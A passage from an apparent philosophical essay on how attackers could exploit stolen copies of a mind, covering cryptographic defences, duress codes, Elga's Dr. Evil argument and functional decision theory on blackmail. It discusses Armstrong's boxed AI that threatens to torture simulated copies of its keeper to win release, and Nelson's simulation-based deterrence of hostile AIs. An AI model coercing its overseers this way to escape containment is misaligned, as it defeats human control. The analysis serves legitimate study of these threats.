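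Canetti and colleagues' remedy makes the prover's random values depend on the attacker's questions. Before the prover does anything, the attacker, acting as the verifier, must send his questions in a sealed form that he cannot change later. The prover feeds this sealed message into a secret function whose outputs look random, and uses the output as her random value. If the attacker rewinds her and sends the same sealed message, he has to ask the same questions again and gets answers he already has. If he seals different questions, her random value changes too.

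Suppose, in the Schnorr example, that sealing the challenge 2 leads to the random value 4, as before, but sealing 5 leads to 9. The replies are then 10 and 9 + 5 × 3 = 24, which is 2 modulo 11. The attacker subtracts to get 2 − 10 = −8, or 3 modulo 11, then divides by 3 and wrongly concludes that the secret is 1.

A full proof of security takes more than this. For their simplest protocol built on the idea, Canetti and colleagues could prove only that an attacker cannot tell which of several valid secrets the prover is using. They reached full zero-knowledge with a more elaborate protocol, assuming that the discrete logarithm problem is hard to solve. In their identification scheme, the prover shows that a certain statement is true, but not that she knows a secret in the strict sense, because a rewinding attacker could extract the secret from a proof of knowledge. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues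 (2001), in *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*, later recovered a form of proof of knowledge by relaxing the definition, and Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, studied protocols in which the attacker may reset either side.

These protocols would not protect the treasurer in conversation. They work because the prover does nothing but answer questions that her opponent has sealed in advance. The copy hears whatever the attacker chooses to say, and he can learn something from almost any reaction. The protocols also work only if he cannot read the prover's memory. If the treasurer kept a cryptographic key as ordinary data in the stolen file, he could copy it without asking her anything.

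### Leaving a copy nothing to reveal

The treasurer could train herself to resist interrogation. If the training cuts her chance of yielding in each run by a factor of ten, the attacker needs ten times as many runs, which he will eventually be able to afford as computing gets cheaper. But if the stolen file doesn't contain the secret, no number of runs will extract it. This is the best argument for limiting what a copy knows rather than training it to resist. A company can also check whether the secret has been kept out of the file, whereas nobody can know how a mind will behave in the worst of 100,000 interrogations.

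The company could use Schnorr's arithmetic to split the secret between two people. If the secret is again 3 and the random value is again 4, the company gives the treasurer the numbers 2 and 10, and gives a director 5 and 8. Neither pair alone reveals anything about the secret, but someone with both pairs can calculate it as the attacker did above.

If one server holds both backups, a thief will take both and can interrogate the two copies separately. Splitting the secret between two people then roughly doubles his work. It protects the secret better if he can't check one half on its own. If each copy gives a hundred false answers for every true one, only about one pair in 10,000 is right, and he has only three guesses. He could still look for answers that recur across interrogations, so the company would be safer keeping the two people's backups in different places.

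A company can also change its secrets, but the treasurer won't notice if someone copies her file, so the company has to change them on a schedule, and frequently. A password that lasts a week gives an attacker who runs her at a thousand times human speed about 19 subjective years. A code that a separate device replaces every 30 seconds gives him a little over eight subjective hours on each machine, and if the codes are only on the device, the copy never knew them. The company cannot replace facts the treasurer knows, such as a planned merger or where a colleague is hiding, in the way it replaces a password.

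Another idea is to give people secrets that they can use but cannot state. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) trained people on a computer game in which circles fall down six columns and the player presses the matching key when one reaches the bottom. The game kept repeating a hidden sequence of 30 keystrokes, one of about 248 billion possible sequences. After 30 to 45 minutes, players hit 79.2% of the circles in the hidden sequence and 70.6% in sequences they hadn't practised. They could not have written the hidden sequence down, although they rated it as slightly more familiar than others. To log in, a player would play again and do reliably better on the hidden sequence. Only 25 of the 35 people in the first experiment individually showed a clear enough difference, so the method would need to be more reliable to work as a login system.

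Bojinov and colleagues designed this to defeat a kidnapper who forces someone to reveal a password. Their argument that it is safe relies on the captives being human. They assume the kidnapper can put each captive through at most 100,000 tests, which would take about a year without a break. In that time the testing might muddle or erase the memory, or the employer might notice the captive's absence and cancel the login.

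A stolen copy removes all these protections. Each reset restores its memory exactly, and no one is missing from work. Testing all 248 billion sequences would still take over two million subjective years, but the attacker could look for fragments of the right one. Bojinov and colleagues tried such an attack on 34 people, playing them every possible group of three keystrokes ten times. The participants scored 73.9% on groups from their own sequence and 73.2% on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

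If the difference is real, though, he could detect it by using resets. About 10,000 repetitions from the same snapshot would reduce the random error for each group to about a fifth of the difference, and would take only a few hours at a thousand times human speed. If the difference isn't real, he can try longer fragments, which Bojinov and colleagues think would probably reveal something.

The thief may not need to discover the sequence, because the copy can play the game for him. Bojinov and colleagues therefore require the user to appear in person, in front of a guard, but an emulated person has no body to show. The nearest equivalent is the rule that the treasurer must approve large payments from inside the company's network, since the thief's copy is outside it.

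Duress codes instead give the victim something false to reveal, such as a second password that appears to work but secretly raises an alarm. Clark and Hengartner's *Panic Passwords* shows that the ordinary version with two passwords protects people only in narrow circumstances. It suits a burglar alarm, because a burglar cannot risk setting off even one silent alert, but it fails against an attacker who needs only one genuine login. He can make the victim log in twice with different passwords, one of which must be real. He can also make her write both down and then pick one at random himself, which gives him an even chance of getting the real one.

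They propose two main repairs: locking the account when the system receives two different passwords within a short time, or giving the user a rule for generating an almost endless supply of duress passwords.

Comparing runs weakens both lockouts and duress codes. The attacker can collect passwords from copies without contacting the real system, so he triggers no lockout or alarm while he decides which one to use. Copies that he fools with an imitation office will type the real password, and copies that he threatens will give the duress code, so he can tell which is which. An endless supply of duress passwords may even help him, because the false answers will vary from run to run and the real one will stand out once it has appeared a few times. A duress code can still deter an attacker who isn't sure of his answer, since a wrong guess can alert the company, but more runs will make him surer.

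Removing secrets from the treasurer's mind can make things worse for her copies, because an attacker who doesn't know about the precaution, or doesn't believe in it, may keep questioning them for answers they don't have. The company should therefore announce what its staff don't know, and make the claim easy to verify.

### Searching for the words that persuade her

An attacker can also use the copy to work out how to persuade the original. Suppose he writes 1,000 messages asking the treasurer to approve a payment and tries each one once on a fresh run of the copy. Ten succeed, some by luck, so he tests those ten another hundred times each and finds one that works 60 times. He sends it to the treasurer. She sees only that message, which seems to answer every doubt she has. Anyone with access to a language model can search in the same way, by sampling its answers until they get one they want.

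Keeping secrets out of the treasurer's mind is no defence here, because the attacker wants her to do something only she can do. His main difficulty is that she has changed since the backup. She has read other things, may be in a different mood, and may have heard about the theft. A message that works on 60% of runs from an old snapshot could be much less likely to work on her, and if it fails, he cannot reset her and she will be on her guard.

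If she knows that someone has her file, she should trust her own judgement of such messages less than usual. An attacker who has tested a thousand arguments on her copy will send her one that convinced it, whether or not the argument is true. It would be safer to require a second approver whose backups are stored elsewhere, or a day's delay so that she can check the story with her employer. She could also decide in advance never to approve a payment because of an unsolicited message, however convincing. But if she made that decision before the backup, her copy remembers it too, and the attacker can measure how often the copy keeps to it.

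## The case for yielding when you may be the copy

An attacker might tell the treasurer that a copy of her is reading the same message in an identical office, and that he will torture the copy unless it approves the payment. She could be that copy, so she has to fear for herself even if she doesn't care about copies.

Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), argued for giving in to a threat of this kind. In his story, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to him that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so both are now reading the letter. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, and will torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows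 that the Force never lies or misleads.

Elga thinks that once Dr. Evil has read the letter, he should consider it exactly as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. He would therefore be mistaken to reply that he knows who he is and that a deluded duplicate in a laboratory is no concern of his. His plans aren't worth the risk of torture, so he should surrender.

### Why both deserve equal credence

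Elga starts with O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at one, he can't work out the time from the fact that he remembers no earlier waking, because he would remember none at two either. Similarly, Dr. Evil can't use his childhood memories to rule out being the duplicate, because the duplicate has them too.

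This explains why Dr. Evil should be unsure, but not why he should be evenly divided. For that, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and that Al and the duplicate wake in states that feel exactly the same. Al knows the plan beforehand. Elga then adds a coin toss, with a 10% chance of heads, that makes no difference to the duplication. Write *A* for "I am Al", *D* for "I am the duplicate", and *H* and *T* for heads and tails. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

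- P(*H*) = 0.1, because he knew the coin's chances before he slept and has learned nothing about the toss.
- P(*H* given *A*) = 0.1, because the researchers duplicate him whichever way the coin lands, so finding out that he is Al would tell him nothing about it.
- P(*H* given *HA* or *TD*) = 0.1. In other words, if he learned only that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, he should still give heads 10%.

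The rest is arithmetic. The last two claims together mean that

P(*HA*) / [P(*HA*) + P(*TA*)] = P(*HA*) / [P(*HA*) + P(*TD*)],

so P(*TA*) and P(*TD*) are equal. They add up to 0.9, so each is 0.45. For heads to have a credence of 10% given that he is Al, P(*HA*) must be 0.05, which is a tenth of 0.05 + 0.45. His credence that he is Al is therefore 0.45 + 0.05, or one half.

Elga recognises that the last claim is controversial and defends it with another thought experiment. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Elga holds that he should still give heads 10%, since he was sure all along that somebody would wake up feeling like this. If whoever woke trusted his memory of being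 Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Elga generalises the result using centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked, so it completely specifies a situation someone might be in. He calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals cannot tell their states apart. His indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence.

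Elga's principle applies only among individuals who exist in the same possible world. He considers it absurd to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat in some different world as to be living your ordinary life. He borrows a story from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man is dusting brains in vats and notices that the program feeding them experiences is labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". Because those brains exist in his own world, the man has good reason to wonder whether he is one of them.

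The principle therefore helps the treasurer divide her credence assuming the attacker has made copies, but it doesn't help her decide whether he has made any.

### From one copy to a million

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, described a more extreme version in 2010. A keeper has confined a very capable AI to a computer that can only exchange text with him. He has refused to release it and is about to leave when it threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that it will start each copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and begin the torture only if the copy decides not to release the AI. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

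The keeper and the treasurer can use the same rule. Let *m* be the number of copies, *T* the harm to a copy that refuses, and *S* the original's loss if it yields. Assume for now that the attacker leaves a copy alone once it yields. That copy then loses nothing, because its payment moves no real money. There are *m* + 1 readers, so by the indifference principle each should give a credence of 1/(*m* + 1) to being the original and *m*/(*m* + 1) to being a copy. If a reader refuses, she suffers *T* only if she is a copy, so her expected loss is *mT*/(*m* + 1). If she yields, she loses *S* only if she is the original, so her expected loss is *S*/(*m* + 1). She should yield if *mT* is greater than *S*.

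Suppose that the payment still costs her 100 and that being tortured would be a loss of 400. With one copy, her expected loss is 200 if she refuses and 50 if she yields. With a million copies, it is almost 400 if she refuses and about 0.0001 if she yields. She would do best to yield even if the payment cost her 300 million. The attacker could also threaten something far milder than torture, since with a million copies she would do best to pay 100 to avoid any harm greater than 0.0001.

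Armstrong's keeper has much more to lose. If he expects a released AI to kill all eight billion people, and it has a million copies of him, he should yield only if a thousand years of torture for one person is worse than 8,000 deaths. So he may refuse even if he is almost certain that he is a copy.

Suppose someone knew she was the original but cared about each copy as much as about herself. If her refusal meant torture for all the copies, she would also compare *mT* with *S*. Doubt about whether she is the original or a copy therefore makes a selfish person as easy to threaten as an unselfish one.

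Elga stipulates that the letter is true, but the treasurer can't be sure that her message is. Suppose that, before considering that she might be a copy, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the attacker has really made a million copies. She could keep her credence in his story at 10% and divide it among the original and the copies. Her credence that she is a copy would then stay below 10%, and she should refuse, because at these values yielding is better only above 20%. Or she could reason that a million more minds are reading this message if the story is true than if it is false, so her reading it is evidence for the story. The odds would then be 100,000 to one in favor of her being a copy, and she should yield.

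Both ways of reasoning satisfy Elga's principle, which applies only within one world. They correspond to rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads on waking should be one half or one third. Elga argued for one third in 2000, and the same reasoning favours yielding in the treasurer's case. That reasoning also exposes her to a form of Pascal's mugging, because the attacker can make his story more believable by claiming more copies, unless her initial credence in it falls fast enough as the claimed number grows.

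### Copies on the victim's side

Elga admits he isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. When he read the letter, he would conclude that he was probably one of them and should not surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could pre-empt this with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could create millions. Elga dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth could depend on this kind of "brain race".

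Elga argues that Dr. Evil can rely on his memories to know what happened to Dr. Evil, but not to know whether he is Dr. Evil. Elga is replying to the objection that Dr. Evil knows about the brains only because he remembers installing them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should also trust that he isn't one of them.

Suppose the treasurer's employer has made *k* counter-copies and will torture each one that approves the payment. There are now *m* + *k* + 1 readers. Refusing has an expected loss of *mT*/(*m* + *k* + 1), and yielding has an expected loss of (*S* + *kT*)/(*m* + *k* + 1). She should yield only if (*m* − *k*)*T* is greater than *S*.

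| Attacker's copies | Counter-copies | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from yielding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 50 | Yield |
| 1 | 1 | 133 | 167 | Refuse |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 400 | 0.0001 | Yield |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 | Yield |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 200 | Refuse, by 0.00005 |

The employer has to make almost as many copies as the thief, and even then the treasurer faces about an even chance of torture whatever she does. She also has to guess how many copies each side has made. The employer has one advantage, which is that it can show its counter-copies everything the original sees as she sees it, while the thief may have only an old backup.

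The employer could instead promise each counter-copy a reward *R* for refusing. She should then yield only if *mT* is greater than *S* + *kR*. This is kinder, but if it works and everyone refuses, the employer has to provide every reward, whereas it would never have to carry out a threat. For its staff to believe the threat, however, the employer would have to be willing to torture them.

### Whether equal credence is justified

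In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that Elga assumes what he is trying to prove in his coma experiment. Suppose Al would be 90% sure of being Al if both he and the duplicate woke up. In the coma experiment, he should then give equal weight to being Al after heads (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) and being the duplicate after tails (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), so his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he initially thought he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

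Azhar and colleagues are right that this leaves the principle without a proof. When they put the objection to Elga, he replied that anyone who finds the claim about the coin plausible in its own right could accept it as a premise without defending it. But they also call equal credence "a very reasonable principle" when there is no reason to favour either possibility, and that is all the treasurer needs. With one copy, she should refuse only if she is more than 80% sure that she is the original. With a million copies, she would have to be that sure while knowing that a million others had exactly the same grounds and were wrong.

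In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson objects more fundamentally that the principle confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same precise probability, but nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks not knowing which duplicate you are is like the nuclear case. Al can treat the two possibilities alike without giving each exactly one half, for example by letting his credence in each range from 0.2 to 0.8.

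Weatherson thinks the coma experiment supports him. He compares it to a horse race with six runners in which a gambler called Mack rolls a fair die to choose his horse. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, gives a two on the die a probability of one sixth, but has no definite probability for horse two winning. Then she learns that Mack has won. This tells her that the die showed a two if and only if horse two won, so she no longer has a definite probability for the die showing a two either. Likewise, when Al wakes, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Because he has no definite probability for being Al, he no longer has one for heads. Elga is right that Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

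How much this would help the treasurer depends on how wide her range is. If her credence that she is the single copy runs from 0.4 to 0.6, her expected loss is at least 160 if she refuses and at most 60 if she yields, so she should still yield. If it runs from 0 to 1, the two ranges of expected loss overlap and she needs a further rule. A cautious rule is to choose the option with the better worst case. Under that rule she would yield, because her loss could reach 400 if she refuses but only 100 if she yields.

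The number of copies no longer matters under this rule, because if she can't rule out any credence, she compares *T* with *S* rather than *mT* with *S*. The keeper, who thinks that releasing the AI is worse than his own torture, would refuse whether the AI had one copy of him or a million. So Weatherson's objection removes the attacker's gain from adding copies, but it doesn't help a victim threatened with something worse than the demand.

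Weatherson also questions whether the original and the copy have the same evidence. On Timothy Williamson's theory, a person's evidence consists of what she knows. The treasurer knows that she is in her office, while the copy only seems to know it, so the treasurer would be entitled to dismiss the idea that she is the copy. Weatherson doesn't rely on this theory, but he thinks that being unsure whether some such theory is true is enough to make Al's credence imprecise. The theory offers the treasurer little comfort in practice, because the copy would feel just as entitled to dismiss the idea.

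### Infinitely many duplicates

Weatherson's other main objection is that the principle leads to paradoxes. In his example, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many immortal duplicates of a woman called Morgan. He writes each one's serial number on her left leg in ink that she can't see. Every fifty years he wipes all their memories and writes the number of wipes so far on each one's right leg. Morgan wonders whether the number on her left leg is at least as large as the number on her right.

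Suppose the left number is 57. Then 58 possible right numbers make the answer yes, and infinitely many make it no. By indifference, the probability of yes is zero, as it would be for any other left number. Now suppose instead that the right number is 68. Then only 68 possible left numbers make the answer no, and infinitely many make it yes, so the probability of yes is one, as it would be for any other right number. Morgan seems to have proved both that the answer is certainly yes and that it is certainly no.

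Weatherson concedes that this isn't strictly a contradiction. Morgan can avoid one by rejecting the assumption that if something has the same probability whatever her left number is, it has that probability overall. He finds this assumption more plausible than Elga's principle, so he would reject Elga's principle instead.

Weatherson argues against keeping the indifference principle only for finite cases, which one could do because no attacker can run infinitely many copies. In his example, an infinite number of copies is possible but has a probability of zero. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands six. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates and rolls again. If this roll is a six, he tortures both duplicates. If not, he releases them, makes two duplicates of each and continues in the same way until a six comes up. (If none ever does, he tortures everyone.) Whenever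 the process stops, he has tortured more than half of all the Odysseuses who ever existed, whether that is one out of one, two out of three or four out of seven. Under the principle, each Odysseus should therefore put his chance of torture above one half, even though the die gives him a one in six chance.

This case still assumes that the number of duplicates has no limit. An attacker with finite hardware can only make batches up to a certain size, and when he reaches the largest, five times out of six he rolls something other than six and tortures nobody. With that limit, it is no longer true that most duplicates suffer whatever the total, so the conflict disappears. These paradoxes count against indifference as a universal law, but not against the treasurer using it for a thousand copies.

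### What a copy's surrender is worth

If the keeper is a copy, he should surrender to Armstrong's AI, because he avoids torture and loses nothing by doing so. Some people object that a copy can't release anyone, so his surrender gains the AI nothing and he may as well refuse. But his reason for surrendering is to avoid torture, and it doesn't depend on whether the AI gains anything.

The AI's motives do matter to whether it carries out the threat, since it gains nothing by torturing a copy that has already refused. If *p* is again the chance that the attacker carries out the threat, the treasurer should yield if *pmT* is greater than *S*. With one copy, *p* still has to be above one quarter. With a million, it only has to be above one in four million, so she should yield even to a threat that is almost certainly empty, provided she is sure that the copies exist.

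She has much less reason to be sure of that, because bluffing is easier. If she keeps her credence in his story fixed, as described above, the number of copies he claims can't make up for her doubt.

She can also doubt that a copy that gives in will be spared. If the attacker deletes it, and she thinks of deletion as death, then surrendering harms the copy too. If *U* is the harm a copy suffers after surrendering, she should yield only if *m*(*T* − *U*) is greater than *S*. She has no reason to yield to an attacker who treats copies equally badly whether or not they yield, so he needs her to believe both that he will torture copies that refuse and that he will treat copies that surrender better.

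Refusing might also discourage an attacker who tries the message on copies first, but that is an argument for refusing as a policy.

### Whether the copies would be good enough

The indifference principle applies only if the treasurer can't tell her own state from a copy's. Armstrong's AI would find it hard to meet this condition because it knows the keeper only through text. It couldn't know what his grandmother's kitchen smelled like, for example, unless he had told it. If he typed 5,000 words a day for a year, the AI would have about 11 megabytes to work from. At the rate used earlier, storing a human brain would take more than a petabyte, roughly a hundred million times as much.

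The AI could invent a childhood for each copy, and the copy would have no real one to compare it with, so the keeper might wonder whether his own memories were invented. If they were, the real keeper would have different memories, and the world would not be as he believes. This is a doubt about which world is actual, like the doubt about being a brain in a vat, and Elga's principle doesn't require him to take it seriously. In the Dr. Evil case, Elga explicitly assumes that Dr. Evil is confident nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. Some philosophers accept wider principles that cover minds with merely similar experiences, and those would give the keeper more to worry about.

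A thief who has stolen the treasurer's file doesn't have this problem, because the file contains her real childhood memories. It lacks whatever has happened to her since the backup, so he would do best to send the message just after a backup, or to keep his access to the server and copy her as she reads it.

She might look for flaws in the office around her, but finding none would prove little. The attacker can reset any copy that notices a flaw, so the only copies that read the message are those that noticed nothing. Doubting the quality of the copy is therefore a poor answer for an emulation whose file someone has stolen, though it is a good one for a human at a keyboard.

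### Using the same doubt against a hostile AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed that people could use this kind of doubt to defend themselves against hostile AIs. They would commit to simulating such AIs in future, if they ever could, and to thwarting any that attacked humanity. A real hostile AI that could not rule out being in one of these simulations might then leave people alone. In his blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted the similarity to the Dr. Evil case. He guessed that Elga himself would not surrender, but conceded that nobody could test this.

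Suppose a hostile AI wants only to finish a long calculation. It has a 99% chance of finishing if it takes over the Earth and a 95% chance if it spares humanity. If it is in a simulation, the operators will switch it off if it attacks and let it carry on if it spares the simulated people. It should spare humanity if it puts the chance that it is in such a simulation above about 4%. If sparing humanity cut its chance of finishing to 50%, that threshold would rise to about one half. The proposal therefore works best on an AI that loses little by leaving people alone.

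It also requires an AI that can get what it wants inside a simulation. An AI that wants calculations done can get them there, but a paperclip maximizer gains nothing from simulated paperclips, so the operators have nothing to take from it.

Nelson listed other reasons an AI might be impossible to deter. It might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a simulation, or its creators might have programmed it to assume that it wasn't. It might aim never to let anyone manipulate it. It might also create many simulated copies of itself, which would start Elga's brain race with the AI in Dr. Evil's position. Nelson thought the plan had a small but not negligible chance of working and might be worth trying as a last line of defence. *Message to Any Future AI* later used the idea, which it called "Rolf Nelson's attack", in trying to persuade a future AI that someone may be testing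 how it treats humans.

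## The case for refusing every threat as a policy

People who favour refusing judge the treasurer's policy by all the threats it attracts or prevents, whereas the argument for yielding starts once she has been threatened and can only choose between two losses. An attacker deciding whom to threaten has nothing to gain by choosing her if he knows that she never pays. When a threat does arrive, people who favour refusing think she should do what the best policy requires, even if paying would be the smaller loss on that occasion.

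Most people who have considered the question agree that, if she can, she should bind herself in advance to refuse. They disagree about whether refusing is still rational once a threat has arrived anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that it is.

### Choosing the output of a decision procedure

Functional decision theory competes with two older theories. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, taking as given everything the act cannot influence. Evidential decision theory tells her to choose the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen, so a mere correlation between an act and a good outcome counts in the act's favour. Functional decision theory treats her reasoning as a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and produces a choice. It tells her to choose the output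 that would lead to the best results, counting its effects wherever somebody computes or predicts the function.

In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner notices that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. A functional reasoner notices that her twin is reasoning the same way and will reach the same conclusion, so she cooperates and each gets $1,000,000. They compare such pairs to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer to a sum while the other's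 answer stays the same. Someone who can predict a person accurately is, in effect, doing the same calculation as that person.

They apply this to a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The victim receives the blackmail letter.

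A causal reasoner takes it as given that the program is running, so she pays $1,000 rather than lose $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner also pays, because once she has the letter, learning that she had paid would be much better news than learning that she had refused. The blackmailer can foresee that either reasoner will pay, so she runs the program.

A functional reasoner compares two possible outputs of her decision procedure when a letter arrives: paying and refusing. If she would pay, the blackmailer predicts this and runs the program, and she loses $1,000. If she would refuse, the blackmailer predicts that and never runs it, so she loses nothing. She would therefore refuse even with the letter in her hand, and so no letter comes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential reasoners would both pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse. A functional reasoner doesn't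 need to, because she always acts as she would have bound herself to act.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a stranger kind of extortion that also works on evidential reasoners. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it is true. He writes to her only if the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading his letter, or if it has termites and she won't pay. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying would show that the house is sound. Causal and functional reasoners refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. A treasurer who reasoned evidentially could get the same kind of letter about whether anyone has stolen her file, and she would pay even though the sender had stolen nothing.

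### How well the attacker must predict

Real blackmailers make mistakes. Suppose one always threatens people who would pay, but also mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Refusers then have an expected loss of $900, while payers lose $1,000, so Yudkowsky and Soares say a victim should refuse even when she knows the blackmailer has misjudged her. They add that she should pay if the error rate is 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, because a refuser's expected loss would be only $110 at 0.011% but $1,100 at 0.11%.

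More generally, let *P* be the payment demanded, *D* the damage if the victim refuses, and *a* the chance that the attacker predicts correctly, whether the victim is a payer or a refuser. He threatens a payer with probability *a*, so her expected loss is *aP*. He threatens a refuser only by mistake, so her expected loss is (1 − *a*)*D*. Refusing is the better policy if

(1 − *a*)*D* < *aP*, which means that *a* > *D*/(*D* + *P*).

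With a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer's predictions are more than about 99.9% accurate. Against a less accurate blackmailer, it recommends paying, so it doesn't support refusing every threat.

The formula assumes that the damage always follows a refusal. If the attacker carries out his threat only with probability *p*, then *pD* replaces *D*. Suppose the treasurer values the payment at −100 and the torture of a copy at −400. If the attacker always carries out his threats, refusing is the better policy only if he predicts with more than 80% accuracy. If he carries them out a quarter of the time, the threshold falls to 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss.

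Threatening more copies makes refusal much harder to justify, assuming that she cares about each of them and believes the threat.

| Copies the attacker would torture | Accuracy above which refusing is better | Mistakes the treasurer can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 in 5 |
| 1,000 | 99.975% | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999975% | about 1 in 4 million |

No human judges character correctly 3,999 times out of 4,000, but an attacker who holds a snapshot of his target's mind can test a threat on a copy. His errors then come from differences between the copy and the original, such as her experiences since the backup.

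They also come from any inconsistency in her. Suppose she pays with probability *q* each time she faces this message, and the attacker threatens her only if a single test copy pays. He then threatens her with probability *q*, and she pays with probability *q*, so her expected loss is *q*[*qP* + (1 − *q*)*D*]. With a payment of 100 and one copy, she loses nothing if she never pays, 100 if she always does, and 125 on average if she pays half the time. She does better than by always paying only if *q* is below *P*/(*D* − *P*), which is one third for one copy and about one in 4,000 for a thousand. Someone who usually refuses can therefore be worse off than someone who always pays.

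### When the original and the copies decide alike

Functional decision theory fits copyable minds well, because an exact copy runs the same decision procedure as the original. Levinstein and Soares hold that when an agent imagines her procedure giving a different output, she should imagine every instance of it doing so. In Armstrong's case, a boxed AI threatens to torture a million copies of its keeper. If the copies are exact, the keeper should imagine himself and his copies either all surrendering or all refusing.

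This does not by itself favour refusing. Under the earlier rule, if *m* copies already exist and the AI will certainly keep its word, the keeper should still surrender if *mT*, the total harm to the copies, is greater than *S*, the harm from letting the AI out. Refusing can be better because the AI may have decided whether to make the copies by predicting his answer. If it predicts with accuracy *a*, the average harm is *aS* if he surrenders and (1 − *a*)*mT* if he refuses, so refusing is better if *a* is above *mT*/(*mT* + *S*).

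An AI that knows too little about the keeper to copy him convincingly might still predict him quite well, because guessing one yes-or-no answer takes much less information than reconstructing his childhood.

If an attacker already holds a copy and is determined to carry out his threat, refusing doesn't protect that copy from torture, and only others benefit from the policy. Suppose that one of the ten attackers a year in the earlier example goes ahead whatever the treasurer's policy is. Paying would cost her 1,000 and refusing leads to a loss of 400, so refusing is better by 600 overall. But the copy suffers that whole loss, while the original keeps her 1,000.

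A copy that cares only about itself may well object to this policy. A defender could answer that the original and the copy were one person before the backup and that, if Parfit is right, she had reason to care about all her successors. Refusing lowered the risk that any of them would wake up on a torturer's machine. The copy remembers choosing the policy, which was a good choice at the time, but it can still ask why it should stick to it now.

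### Whether someone already facing blackmail should pay

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, puts this question in its simplest form. He imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never face a similar situation, so refusing would not deter future threats. Schwarz thinks you would be "insane" not to pay. A different sort of person might never have been threatened, he argues, but you have been, and you can't choose to change that.

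Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, but he disputes the claim that functional reasoners do better. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Over whole lifetimes, refusers may do better because they receive fewer letters. The two sides disagree about which comparison matters, so neither comparison settles the dispute. He adds that functional reasoners would do badly in a world where somebody punished them for their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on how they decide. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness.

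The philosopher William MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. To show that functional decision theory violates this principle, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes two open boxes, one of which you must take. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your choices again.

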